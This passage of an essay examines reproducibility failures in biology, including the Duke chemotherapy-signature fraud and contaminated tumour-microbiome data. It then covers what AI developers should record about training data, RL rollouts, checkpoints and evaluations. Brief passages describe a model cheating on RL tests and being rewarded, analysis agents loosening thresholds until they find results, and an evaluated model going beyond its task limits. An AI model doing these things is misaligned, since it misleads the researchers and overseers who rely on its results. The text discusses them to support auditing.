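More than a dozen other studies had used the 2020 tables, and Gihawi and colleagues named twelve of them. About a year and a half after the *Nature* retraction, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew one, on predicting patients' survival and response to drugs, after they reran it with an updated pipeline and could not get the original results (*Retraction Note*, 2025). A journal attached an *Expression of Concern* (2024) to another study, on adrenal cancer, while its authors redid their analysis.

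Ge and colleagues found that the same kind of contamination had affected a separate study of fungi in tumours. That study had reported 54,641 reads from the fungus *Malassezia globosa* in one sample, where Ge and colleagues found four. Nearly all the misidentified reads matched two pieces of human DNA in the fungus's published genome. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information removed both pieces in December 2023, so anyone checking such a study needs to know which version of the genome it used.

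### Data and details that nobody kept

*Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses* (Ioannidis and colleagues, 2009) examined 18 articles published in *Nature Genetics* in 2005 and 2006. All of them used microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Two teams of analysts independently tried to redo one table or figure from each article. They reproduced two of the 18 in principle and six partially or with some discrepancies, and could not reproduce the other ten.

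The main reason for failure was unavailable data. When the analysts got different results, it was mostly because the data or the processing was incompletely described. Eighteen articles from one journal is a small sample, but other researchers have met the same obstacles. *Transcription Analysis of the Myometrium of Labouring and Non-Labouring Women*, a microarray study of the muscle of the womb, set out to combine its results with those of earlier studies, but could get raw data for only two of the ten eligible ones.

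Missing settings are also common. *Investigating reproducibility and tracking provenance* (Kanwal, Khan and colleagues, 2017) cites a check of 50 randomly chosen papers that had used BWA, a program for matching reads to a genome. Only seven gave both the version and the full settings.

Sometimes a reanalysis works, but there are few published results to compare it with. *Comparative meta-analysis of transcriptomic studies in spinal muscular atrophy* combined six studies of a muscle-wasting disease. Only four of the genes in its top-ten lists were named in the main text of the original papers, though many others were in supplementary tables. Some of the papers had not published a full list of the genes that differed and the size of each difference. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the mismatch is real disagreement and how much comes from what each group chose to publish.

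### The Duke cancer signatures

In 2006, Anil Potti and colleagues at Duke University claimed they could predict which chemotherapy drugs would work for a patient. They used microarray data from laboratory cancer cells to define a "signature" of gene activity for each drug, then looked for that signature in patients' tumours. The idea excited doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, where Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes tried to reproduce it.

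The Duke team's published description was not detailed enough to follow, so Baggerly and Coombes (2009) worked backwards from the raw data and the reported results to infer what the team must have done. They call this method "forensic bioinformatics" in *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines*.

Some of the errors were very simple. When Baggerly and Coombes recomputed one list of genes, entry after entry differed from the published list by a single row. For example, their list had probe 31322 where Duke's had 31321 (a probe is a spot on the chip that detects one gene). The published genes were therefore not the ones the analysis had selected. They could account for all but four of the probes listed in a 2007 paper on the drug cisplatin. Those four detected DNA repair genes, which the paper had singled out as important, and two of the four were not on the type of chip that the paper's team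 had used.

Baggerly (2025), in *The Importance of Reproducibility in High-Throughput Biology*, also describes how the Duke predictions for single drugs became predictions for combinations. Three combinations had three different rules. Writing P for the probability that a tumour responds to a drug, they were:

- for four drugs, P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ − P₁P₂P₃P₄
- for three drugs, ⅝(P₁ + P₂ + P₃) − ¼
- for two drugs, the larger of P₁ and P₂

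If each drug has a 50% chance of working, the rule for two drugs gives 0.5 and the rule for three gives 0.69. The rule for four gives 1.94, which cannot be a probability, and a reader with the formulas could have found this error in a minute.

Baggerly and Coombes sent their first questions to Duke on 8 November 2006 and their first report of errors 13 days later. The Duke team posted new data and code in early 2007, and some of the numbers changed, but Baggerly and Coombes told them the method still did not work. Clinical trials began that year, but the two analysts did not find out about them until June 2009. They warned in their paper that doctors were by then using the signatures to choose patients' treatments.

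Duke suspended the trials in the autumn of 2009 and started an investigation. That November, during the investigation, the Duke team posted data for 59 ovarian tumours that it had used to validate its predictions. The data came from a larger set in a public archive, so Baggerly and Coombes could compare each sample with the original. They found errors in all 59, with the wrong sample label on 43 and mislabelled genes in the other 16.

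They reported this to Duke and the National Cancer Institute. In January 2010, Duke announced that its investigation had strengthened confidence in the approach, but kept the reviewers' report confidential. Baggerly and Coombes obtained a copy in May through a freedom-of-information request and found no mention of their November findings. Duke suspended the trials again in July 2010 and ended them in November, four years after the first report of errors.

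The trials had enrolled 117 patients. Patients' lawsuits led to at least 11 settlements, the last in 2015. That year, the US Office of Research Integrity officially found fraud, and in 2018 the National Institutes of Health imposed new requirements on Duke.

Baggerly calls the case "pathological", and the fraud makes it a poor guide to how often honest analyses fail. The case may also make better records look more useful than they would have been, since someone who falsifies data can also falsify records. But Baggerly has seen similar problems elsewhere. In his experience, the most common mistakes are simple, such as swapped labels and shifted rows, and incomplete documentation hides them. He and Coombes put their own analysis files online so others could check their reconstruction.

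### Software that no longer runs

An analyst with all the data and complete instructions may still be unable to run an old workflow. *Why Workflows Break* (Zhao, Gomez-Perez and colleagues, 2012) tested 92 workflows written for Taverna, an early workflow manager. Nearly 80% failed to run or gave different results. Many relied on other organisations' online services, some of which had changed or disappeared.

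Samuel and Mietchen ran a much larger test on Jupyter notebooks, which combine code, notes and results in one file. Their program searched PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, for articles that mentioned such notebooks and the code-sharing site GitHub. In 2023 it downloaded the notebooks it could find, installed the software packages they needed and tried to run the Python notebooks.

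| Stage | Notebooks |
|---|---|
| Downloaded | 27,271 |
| Written in Python | 22,578 |
| Selected for a run | 15,817 |
| Packages installed successfully | 10,388 |
| Ran to the end without an error | 1,203 |
| Gave the same results as the original | 879 |

Fewer than 6% of the notebooks selected for a run reproduced the original results. The most common errors came from packages that were missing or would not load, which stopped 6,588 notebooks. Another 1,249 failed on a missing file, either because the authors had not shared it or because the code pointed to a folder on their own computer. The test was fully automatic, so it probably overstates the problem for a patient human analyst, who could often guess which package to install. Some of the 324 notebooks that ran but gave different results may have differed only in trivial details, such as a printed date.

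Samuel and Mietchen had the same trouble with their own study. Their first run, in 2021, took just under five days. The 2023 run covered nearly three times as many notebooks and took 43 days, partly because of a power failure and storage faults. They also had to fix their code where packages had become outdated or incompatible. All 49 code repositories they could not reach in 2021 were still unreachable.

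Kanwal and colleagues built the same workflow in three systems to examine what a workflow's instructions leave out. The workflow looks for places where a person's DNA differs from the reference genome, and they tried it on one chromosome from a widely used test sample. With Cpipe, a ready-made pipeline, they had to work out for themselves how much computing power and storage to rent, and settled on 16 processor cores and 1,000 gigabytes of disk space. Cpipe was also built on the assumption that the user had already installed certain software, prepared the reference files with a separate script, obtained a copyrighted program and arranged the folders in a particular way.

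The people who built the pipeline would have known all of this, which is probably why they did not write it all down. Galaxy users can skip most of the installation, but a workflow from one Galaxy server may not work on another with different tools. Workflows in the Common Workflow Language had the fewest hidden assumptions, because users have to declare the software and computing resources that each workflow needs. Declaring them takes more work at the start, when the author has the least reason to do it.

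### Errors that a perfect processing record would miss

As in the macrophage example, a wrong sample label can make a result false even if all the later records are accurate. The mislabelling of the Duke tumours was discovered only because a public archive held another copy of the data with the correct labels.

Toker, Feng and Pavlidis (2016), in *Whose Sample Is It Anyway?*, checked some labels without a second copy. They compared the sex given in each sample's description with the activity of a few genes that are normally active in only one sex. They found apparent mislabelling in 46% of the human datasets they examined, though usually in only a few samples per dataset. The check cannot detect a swap between two women or two men, so it will have missed many mistakes.

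The archive often has no label to check. Wilks and colleagues say that unreliable or missing descriptions frequently limit the use of recount3. When they plotted 165,880 human samples by gene activity, they had tissue labels for only 41,218. They went through the descriptions of more than 30,000 samples by hand. To separate single-cell samples from whole-tissue samples, they had to build a program that guessed the type from the share of genes with no reads. Their own records of the computation could not fill these gaps, because the original laboratories had never given the archive the missing information.

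Computer records don't cover laboratory work either. After Ge and colleagues removed the human reads from the TCGA data, they still found the gut bacterium *E. coli* in 4,440 of the 5,734 samples and baker's yeast in 2,312. They think most such microbes came from the people and facilities that handled the samples. *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, a 2026 review, warns that such contamination can dominate the results when a sample contains very little microbial DNA.

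In other cases the record contains all the relevant facts, but the analyst draws the wrong conclusion from them. The 2020 microbiome study included both RNA and DNA samples. The laboratories had captured the RNA by a long tail that human messenger RNA has and bacterial RNA lacks. Ge and colleagues argue that any bacterial sequences in those samples are therefore almost certainly contaminants. A full lineage record would have listed the samples and how they were prepared, but a reader would have needed to know about the tails to see the problem.

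Baggerly gives the example of a study that linked vaccines to autism. Its cases came from 1991 to 1998, while its comparison group came only from 1991 and 1992. Anything that changed after 1992 could therefore look like a cause of autism, even if the code was carefully documented.

This gap between a documented analysis and a justified one becomes more pressing when AI agents do the biological analysis. *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics* (Ang, Lipovich and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that choose tools, run them and interpret the output. It stresses that a completed run shows only that the software produced something. For example, an experiment might measure thousands of cells from three patients and three healthy people. If the agent treats each cell as an independent subject, a chance difference between six people can look like overwhelming evidence, even though every step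 ran correctly and appears in the log.

Agents also try again when something fails. Ang and colleagues don't object to a retry that corrects a file path. But an agent that gets an empty list of genes might loosen a threshold or switch to a different statistical comparison until it finds something. If the researcher keeps only the last run, readers will see one analysis and won't know how many others came before it. A log of failed tasks would not solve this, because the discarded attempts may have run without errors.

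Ang and colleagues propose a reporting framework, THREAD-Bio, that would link each biological claim to the original question, the data, the agent's decisions, the evidence for and against, and the people who approved it. A reviewer could then see where the agent changed the threshold and why, but would still have to judge whether the reason was good. Ang and colleagues do not think that agreement among several AI agents can replace independent biological validation.

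### What separated the successes from the failures

Access to the original data made the most difference. The recount3 team and the critics of the microbiome study both took their reads from archives that the original authors did not control. Ioannidis and colleagues failed mainly where there were no data to analyse. Because the archive had kept the originals, Baggerly and Coombes could show that all of Duke's validation data were wrong.

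Working copies of the old software mattered less than one might expect. Wilks and colleagues processed old reads with a new workflow, and Gihawi and colleagues recounted the microbes with a different database and a newer human genome. The old classifier code helped show that the classifiers could succeed without any real signal, but the original paper's counts would have been in doubt even without that code. This is only partly reassuring for AI, because nobody can retrain a frontier model from its original data for a few cents. AI auditors would have to rely more on saved intermediate results, which helped Gihawi and colleagues isolate the normalisation step.

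The investigators also needed to know a fact from outside the record that the result could contradict, such as which probes were on a chip or that a shrimp virus does not belong in a human tumour. A researcher without that knowledge could have followed all the same files and found nothing wrong.

Finally, someone with authority had to act on the findings. *Nature* retracted the microbiome paper less than nine months after Gihawi and colleagues published their critique. Baggerly and Coombes reported errors to Duke within two weeks of their first questions, before any of the trials had begun, but Duke did not end the trials until four years later. Better records would have saved the two analysts a lot of reconstruction, but most of the delay came after they had reported the errors.

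## Recording how a model was trained

An AI developer can rarely afford to start again from the original data, as biologists often could, so it has to decide in advance what to save at each stage of training. The Olmo 3 paper (Ettinger et al.) is a useful guide because it describes nearly every step of the model's training, including some that are awkward to record.

### Pretraining

The record should start with each document's source and collection date. Olmo 3's web pages come from 104 snapshots by Common Crawl, an organisation that archives the web, and run up to the end of December 2024. The model's copy of Wikipedia is from March 2023, though, and its papers from the preprint server arXiv stop in April 2023. An investigator trying to explain an outdated answer would want to know that the Wikipedia copy was 21 months older than the newest web pages. Web pages change, so the record needs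 a hash of the collected text as well as the page's address.

Most of what a crawler collects never reaches the model. This is what happened to Olmo 3's web pages:

| Step | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Collection | 252.6 |
| Filters for spam, adult sites, length, repetition and language | 38.8 |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 |
| Removal of passages repeated across documents | 9.7 |

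Totals like these don't show an investigator which step removed a particular page. To make that traceable, the developer has to save the version and settings of every filter and label each rejected document with the filter that rejected it. Versions matter because filters change during a project. The Olmo team wrote a program to remove test questions from its midtraining data, but a processing fault caused the first version to miss questions from SQuAD, a reading test. The team published the settings for both the early and the final version, so an outsider can run both versions and compare them.

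Some filters are models. For academic PDFs, the team used Google's Gemma 3 12B to look for personal information on the first page of each document. A smaller Gemma model then identified the type of document, since a name and an employer are harmless on a conference paper but not on a bank statement. Another model, trained on examples that included people's conversations with chatbots, scored the quality of web pages. If that filter gives low scores to a dialect or a subject, the training data will contain less of it, and nobody can check this later unless the filter and its scores were saved.

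Removing duplicates changes how often the model trains on a text. Suppose 500 websites carry slightly different copies of the same article. The Olmo pipeline keeps the most recently crawled copy, but later it repeats the highest-quality pages up to seven times and drops the lowest-quality ones. The model might train on the article seven times, once or never. An investigator would need both the number of copies found and the number used in training.

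Mixture weights are the shares of training text that come from each source. Web pages made up 76.1% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, academic PDFs 13.6% and program code 6.9%. To choose the weights, the team trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mix, and fitted equations that predict test scores from the mix. It then searched for the mix with the best predicted scores. The first round used an existing public collection of web pages because the team hadn't finished preparing its own. A list of only the final percentages would omit both the experiments and this substitution.

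The order of the data can also matter. Ettinger and colleagues cite research suggesting that models memorise most strongly near the end of training, so the same document might have a different effect in the last week of training than in the first. The first model in the series, described in *OLMo* (2024), came with tools for rebuilding the exact order of the training data and looking up the data used at each step.

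A developer can rebuild the order of the training data from the data files, the code version and the random seeds (the starting numbers for a program's random choices) if nothing went wrong during the run. Saving the order directly is safer and takes very little space. The larger Olmo 3 model processed 5.5 trillion tokens in sequences of 8,192, or about 671 million sequences. Storing an eight-byte number for each would take 5.4 gigabytes. The data mix the team published is a reconstruction of what the runs sampled. It includes any document that contributed at least one token, so the model may have seen only part of some documents.

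Seeds are worth recording even though reusing them won't reproduce the same weights. The team midtrained the larger model twice with different seeds, and the resulting models scored 66.8 and 65.4 on its mathematics tests. A one-point difference between two models might therefore come from the seed alone.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining, so the developer can keep every example in full. The record for each example needs to include the source of the prompt, the author of the response, the checks the example passed and the number of times it appears. If a person wrote the response, an anonymous identifier and the instructions they received are usually enough. If a model wrote it, the record needs the model's exact version, the prompt it was given and the sampling settings, which control how varied its responses are.

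The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model was fine-tuned on about 2.25 million examples. Many of the prompts came from existing collections, and other models wrote the responses. For some programming problems, the team generated up to 16 responses and used model-written tests to discard the incorrect ones. The record should include these tests, because a faulty test would leave wrong answers in the training data.

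In preference training, the developer has to keep both responses in each pair. When the Olmo team trained its model to imitate further responses from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, performance fell. The team then paired responses from Qwen3 32B with much worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about one-fiftieth the size, and performance improved. The model was learning from the difference between the two, so a file of only the preferred responses would omit half of the data it learned from.

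Whether a response was preferred or rejected also matters. The team filtered the preferred responses but left the rejected ones unfiltered because their mistakes might be useful. An investigator who searches this data for a strange phrase may find it many times in rejected responses, which training pushed the model away from.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data, whereas the sequencing reads from a tumour stay the same no matter who analyses them. Each update to the model's weights affects the attempts it makes next, so a chance event early in the run can change all the data that follows.

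In Olmo 3's version of RL, the model attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each score with the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i, G is the number of attempts, and Aᵢ is the "advantage", which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. Suppose the model attempts a programming problem eight times and passes twice, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average is 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and the program discards the group and uses another task. Two developers could therefore start with the same list of tasks and end up training on different ones.

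Now suppose the model cheats on the tests in 1% of its attempts at a problem it can't otherwise solve. The chance that at least one of eight attempts cheats is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. Most of the time, the model gets no reward on that problem and learns nothing from it. Occasionally it gets a reward for cheating, and it may then cheat more often on later problems. The recipe, including the tasks, the grader and the settings, is identical in both cases, so an investigator needs the rollouts to find out which one happened.

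For each task, the developer should save the instructions, the starting files, the available tools and the network settings, including which sites the model could reach. If the model can search the web, the record should include the pages it received, because the same search may give different results a month later. Limits on time and memory can also affect the outcome. The Olmo team ran model-written programs on Amazon's cloud, and some of the tests were designed to penalise slow programs, so a program might pass on one machine and run out of time on another.

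The developer should save a copy of the grader and give it a version number. For programming tasks, the Olmo team tried two scoring rules. The first gives the share of tests passed, and the second gives 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A program that passes nine tests out of ten scores 0.9 under the first rule and 0 under the second. For open-ended conversation, Qwen3 32B graded each response between 0 and 1, following a written prompt. Changing one sentence of that prompt could affect what the model being trained learns, so each version of the grader should include its prompt. If a task has several scores, the developer should save each one, as the goblin case showed.

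Each rollout also needs a link to the weights that produced it. In the Olmo system, some machines generate rollouts while others update the weights, so a rollout may come from weights that are slightly out of date. Even with the same weights, the software that generates text assigns slightly different probabilities to tokens than the training software does, and the training software has to correct for this. Someone who wanted to recompute a particular update would need the original token probabilities.

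A model can influence which tasks are chosen for RL before RL begins. For the smaller Olmo 3 Think model, the team generated eight rollouts per prompt and removed prompts that the model solved more than 62.5% of the time. The team didn't have the time or computing power to repeat this for the larger model, so they started from the prompts filtered for the smaller one. The larger model's training data therefore depended partly on which prompts the smaller model could already solve reliably.

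### Checkpoints and the decisions behind them

Each checkpoint's record needs room for more than one parent, because a checkpoint can be made by merging several others. The larger Olmo 3 base model is an average of three checkpoints, saved at steps 10,000, 11,000 and 11,921 of its last training run. That run started from a merger of the two midtraining runs. The fine-tuned version also merges two checkpoints, which were trained at different learning rates (the size of the adjustments made at each step).

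The files behind a model's name can change, so each parent model needs a hash as well as a name. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses several generations of Olmo models. A single table in its appendix lists the chain of checkpoints for each model, from the base model through fine-tuning and preference training to the final release, with a hash for every checkpoint.

The record should also explain why the developer chose one checkpoint over another. The Olmo team used test scores to pick candidates for the fine-tuned model, then asked each candidate a series of "vibe-test" questions to get a feel for its behaviour. Such informal judgements are reasonable, but they are easy to lose and nobody can recover them from the weights.

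Logging these decisions alongside the technical events is the main idea of Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. They imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank has to find out which version was running, what data it was fine-tuned on and who approved it, and the answers are scattered across experiment logs, configuration files and emails. In their proposal, software would add an entry to a single log whenever training starts, an evaluation finishes or a checkpoint is saved. People would add entries of three kinds:

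- an *approval*, such as permission to use a dataset or release a model;
- a *risk waiver*, which permits an exception to the normal rules for a limited time or purpose;
- an *attestation*, which is a statement that something is true, for example that the evaluations are complete.

Each of these entries names the person responsible and gives their reasons, any conditions, and links to the evidence. Ojewale and colleagues built a small working prototype that lets developers who use a popular fine-tuning library add the logging with a few lines of code, and lets managers record approvals by answering questions on the command line. The prototype shows that the software is easy to add, but the researchers haven't yet studied whether busy staff would give honest and complete reasons.

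The format would need some additions for a frontier model. Each entry has one field for a model and one for a dataset, so the parents of a merged checkpoint would have to go into a free-form "details" field, where different teams might record them differently. The training events it lists also suit fine-tuning better than RL, because none is specific to rollouts, graders or task environments.

### Models trained on other models' output

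The Allen Institute published Olmo 3's training data, but much of it came from models whose own training data is not public. The table lists some of the outside models that contributed to the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think.

| Stage | Outside model | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Gemma 3 (Google) | Flags for PDFs containing personal information |
| Midtraining | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | Multiple-choice questions based on Reddit discussions |
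| Midtraining | GPT-4.1 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | Reasoning about mathematics and programming problems |
| Midtraining | Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Rewritten mathematical web pages |
| Fine-tuning | QwQ-32B (Alibaba) and DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | Reasoning and answers for the model to imitate |
| Preference training | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B (Alibaba) | Preferred and rejected responses |
| RL | Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | Scores for conversational responses |

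Anyone tracing a behaviour back through Olmo 3's data may reach one of these models and be unable to go further. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that biases can pass from one model to the next in this way, and so can proprietary text that the first model's developer collected by accident. The second developer then inherits sources it can't inspect, in addition to its own uncertain ones.

A graph that links only datasets would miss some of these connections. Gemma 3 influenced which PDFs Olmo 3 saw, though it wrote none of them. Qwen3 32B was used twice near the end of training, first to write the preferred responses and then to judge conversation. If Qwen3 32B has an odd habit, preference training could teach it to Olmo 3, and RL could then reward it. An investigator who looked at either stage alone would underestimate Qwen3 32B's influence.

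The Olmo team did look for obvious traces of other models. It removed fine-tuning examples that mentioned other AI developers, and examples with many Chinese characters or "Chinese political values" in the reasoning. Before training the larger model, it also removed responses in which the model claimed to be something other than Olmo. These filters catch traces that a reader or a keyword search could find. A preference for certain arguments or unusual confidence would be much harder to filter out.

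Licences give developers a practical reason to track the ancestry of their training data. SwallowMath, a set of rewritten mathematical web pages, raised the scores of the team's test models, but its makers had used Meta's Llama models, whose licence restricts later use. The team therefore made its own version with Qwen3. It could avoid the restriction this way only because SwallowMath's makers had said which model they used.

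Developers also need records across models to trace faults forwards, from one model to those trained on its output. If QwQ-32B turned out to have a serious fault, such as a tendency to insert insecure code, developers who had trained on its output would need to know quickly, and each would have to search its records by the generating model's name and version. For an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the developer can store a hash of the weights. For a model that runs only on another company's servers, the best available substitute is the name, the date and the full text of each request and response.

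### How much to keep

Storage is cheaper than one might expect for most of these records, as some illustrative figures show.

| Record | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata for the pretraining documents | 10 billion documents × 100 bytes | 1 terabyte |
| RL rollouts | 10 million rollouts × 1 million tokens × 4 bytes | 40 terabytes |
| Checkpoints | 500 checkpoints × 1 trillion parameters × 2 bytes | 1,000 terabytes |

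A common type of hash takes 32 bytes, which leaves 68 of the 100 bytes for the source, the date, the quality score and the number of copies, though a long web address might not fit. Keeping 100 bytes for every document that Olmo 3's web crawl started with, including the rejected ones, would take about 25 terabytes. A one-byte code for the filter that rejected each document would take only 0.25 terabytes.

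The rollout figure assumes very long tasks, like those of agents that work for hours. Olmo 3's rollouts averaged about 14,600 tokens, and ten million rollouts of that length would take about 0.6 terabytes. Four bytes are enough to identify each token, but saving its probability as well would double the total. For comparison, FineWeb, a public set of web text with 15 trillion tokens, takes up 44 terabytes, according to Hohensinner and colleagues. Assuming storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, the 40 terabytes of rollouts would cost $800 a month, which is trivial next to the cost of a frontier training run.

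Checkpoints take up the most storage in a training record because models can be very large and a single run can produce hundreds of checkpoints. The open-weight model Kimi K2 has one trillion parameters, and the first release of OLMo, another model, included more than 500 checkpoints, one for every 1,000 steps. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a proposed standard for grading how open a model is, requires models in its most open class to be released with checkpoints from key stages, training logs and, where applicable, optimizer states. Optimizer states are running averages that the training program uses to decide how far to move each weight. Nobody can properly resume a run from the middle without them, but they can take up several times as much space as the weights.

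A developer could reasonably keep the checkpoints from the start and end of each stage, plus a few in between, and delete the rest. It should keep everything that a person wrote or decided, and all the fine-tuning examples, graders, settings and scores, because these are small and impossible to replace. It can usually reduce hardware readings, such as temperatures and network traffic, to a summary once the run is over.

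Keeping only a sample of rollouts saves space but can lose the evidence an investigator most needs. If a model does something alarming in one rollout out of every 100,000, ten million rollouts would contain about 100 cases. A random 1% sample of those rollouts would contain one case on average, and there is a 37% chance that it would contain none. If the developer has to delete rollouts, it should keep all the scores, the full text of the most unusual attempts and a separate random sample. The random sample is needed to estimate how common a behaviour was, since the unusual attempts alone would exaggerate it.

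A developer that finds bank statements or illegal images in its crawl should delete them, but it can keep a hash and the reason for deletion. Ojewale and colleagues go further and recommend that audit logs favour metadata over raw text to protect privacy. That suits logs of customers' conversations with a deployed system, but not RL rollouts. OpenAI could not have compared rollouts that mentioned goblins with those that didn't if it had kept only their lengths and scores.

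### What developers record in practice

The Olmo 3 release mostly records what worked. The team considered 25 sources of mathematical data for midtraining, ran more than 80 small training experiments on them, and chose five. The paper reports detailed results for the chosen sources, but seeing the rejected ones would also help an outsider understand what the team was looking for.

Marin, a project started at Stanford University, publishes its work as it goes. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, call it an "open lab" that shares its code, data, experiments, settings and training logs. Each experiment has its own public discussion page on GitHub, and the records include failed experiments, according to Marin's project description.

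Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links many of these discussions to charts of the run, the data and a short conclusion. In one experiment, the team extended the final phase of a run called "monumental-jellyfish" to see whether this would improve later fine-tuning. In the entry, the team concludes that some of the model's internal values grew out of control late in that phase, and names a technique that helps. Marin's list of training runs includes several versions of the final phases of its 8-billion-parameter model, all linked to the same discussion. Outsiders can therefore see the alternatives the team tried and its reasons.

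These records are easier for a person to read than for a program to search. The team curates the list of reports by hand and includes only experiments with at least one run or report, so an idea that someone dropped after a conversation may not appear. Some explanations also end up outside these records. The Olmo team found that its model did slightly better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after the team removed leaked copies of the problems from the data. Marin's developers had seen the same effect and attributed it to a mismatch between the formats of the leaked problems and the test, but they discussed this on social media, according to a footnote by Ettinger and colleagues.

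Unlike Olmo and Marin, most open models come with very little information about their origins. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) tried to trace models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. Of the 1,922,385 models there in August 2025, only 136,890 (7.1%) listed any training dataset in their metadata, and 29.6% listed the model they were based on. Many of the models with no listed dataset are probably abandoned experiments. But Jewitt and colleagues then narrowed the search to about 152,000 models that at least one user had "liked", plus the ancestors of those models. Even with datasets inherited from ancestors, they could connect only 39,942 of these, about a quarter, to an identifiable dataset.

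The names that people did supply were often incomplete. Jewitt and colleagues collected 12,514 different dataset names and could match 10,193 of them to a real dataset, leaving nearly one in five unmatched. After further checks, they had 124,278 complete chains, each linking a dataset to a model and then to an application that used the model. Because one popular model can appear in many chains, they contain only 3,338 datasets and 6,664 models.

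Jewitt and colleagues audited the licensing of datasets and models on Hugging Face offered under three common licences, which allow free reuse as long as the licence text and copyright notice stay attached. The full licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. Of the 58 models trained on datasets that had both the text and a notice, only 16 repeated the notice. Among applications on GitHub, where including a licence file is a long-standing custom, 91.9% had the full text. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that the design of the two sites explains much of the difference, since Hugging Face treats the licence as a label to select from a list.

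The audit did not check for most of the records discussed above, such as filter settings, data order or rollouts. Few of the models probably had them, since most didn't name a single dataset. The results for complete chains also come from the better-documented part of the site, and Jewitt and colleagues decline to apply them to the rest. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), another study of licences on Hugging Face, could likewise cover only the 7.1% of models that declare their data.

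Closed developers may keep good records but publish almost none of them. Hohensinner and colleagues attribute the major developers' secrecy to economic and proprietary concerns. Anthropic and OpenAI publish summaries that name only broad kinds of data. An outsider can't tell from these summaries whether a missing record is confidential or never existed.

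## Recording evaluations so that they can be examined again

Developers publish much more about how their models score on tests than about what the models were trained on. Anthropic defines an evaluation as giving a model an input and applying grading logic to its output, so a score depends on the input, the grading and everything the model could use to produce the output. Anyone who doubts a developer's claim that a model is "safer than its predecessor" has to go back to the tests, because the claim means only that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built, according to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026).

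The transcript, the record of one model run outside training, is the most useful thing to keep. It includes the messages, the tool use and, where kept, the model's written reasoning. One run that Anthropic investigated in 2026 contained nearly 1,900 actions, and a reader would have learned almost nothing about it from a pass or fail result.

### What to save besides the score

| Item | What the evaluator should save |
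|---|---|
| Checkpoint | A hash of the weights or, for a model on another company's servers, its exact name and the date |
| System prompt | The full standing instructions, plus any later reminders and their position |
| Tools | The name and version of each tool |
| Token budget | The limit per attempt and the amount used |
| Network access | The permitted connections and the result of a check before the run |
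| Active safeguards | Which filters were on and which were off |
| Task version | A hash of the task files and the starting environment |
| Grader version | The grading code, or the grading model and its prompt |
| Transcripts | Every attempt, including failed and interrupted ones |
| Known broken tasks | Each faulty task, the fault and the date someone found it |

The position of a reminder is worth recording because it can affect what the model does. When Anthropic replayed part of a Claude Mythos 5 transcript with an added reminder to stay within the task's limits, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read. It stopped in only 40% if three turns of its own work followed the reminder.

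The entry for network access has to be separate from the prompt, because the prompt may be wrong. In the Anthropic incidents described below, the prompt wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. An auditor with only the prompt would have concluded that the tests were isolated from the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to verify the network configuration before every cyber evaluation and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment.

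Broken tasks are common enough that evaluation records should list them separately. During a freeze of about a month in spring 2026, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its main RL training mix for problems such as misconfiguration and tasks that did not work. Those were training tasks, but evaluators build test tasks in much the same way. An impossible task lowers every model's score and can lead an agent to look for a solution outside the limits of the test.

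If the grader is a model, the record should show how often it agrees with people, because a two-point lead is weak evidence of a real difference if the grader and human experts disagree on one answer in ten. Anthropic advises researchers to compare graders with experts' labels, report the agreement, and read a sample of transcripts themselves.

### One benchmark, four scores

In this invented example, a developer tests one checkpoint on a benchmark of 100 programming tasks. Each row after the first changes one thing about the original setup.

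| Setup | Solved | Counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with 100,000 tokens per task | 48 | 100 | 48% |
| Budget raised to 500,000 tokens | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Four broken tasks left out | 48 | 96 | 50% |
| Stricter grader, which rejects five of the passing answers | 43 | 100 | 43% |

The developer could describe any of these as the model's score on the benchmark. If a competitor reports 55%, a reader can't tell which model is better without knowing both setups.

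Only the larger budget requires running the model again, because the attempts in the smaller run stopped too early to estimate the 60% from them. If the developer kept the transcripts, anyone with access to them can leave out the broken tasks or apply the stricter grader to the stored answers. They can also estimate the 48% from the larger run by counting the tasks that the model solved within its first 100,000 tokens. This assumes that nobody told the model its budget, since it might have worked faster with a smaller one.

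### Test questions in the training data

A high score is misleading if the model trained on the questions. To check for this, an investigator needs both the evaluation record, which contains the questions, and the training record, which contains the text where they might appear. The usual method is to search the training data for long strings of words that also occur in the test. This misses translated or reworded questions, and the search program can also have faults, as the Olmo team found when the first version of its program missed SQuAD. The search has to cover every training stage before the tested checkpoint and include questions inherited from other datasets, as with Caco-1.3M.

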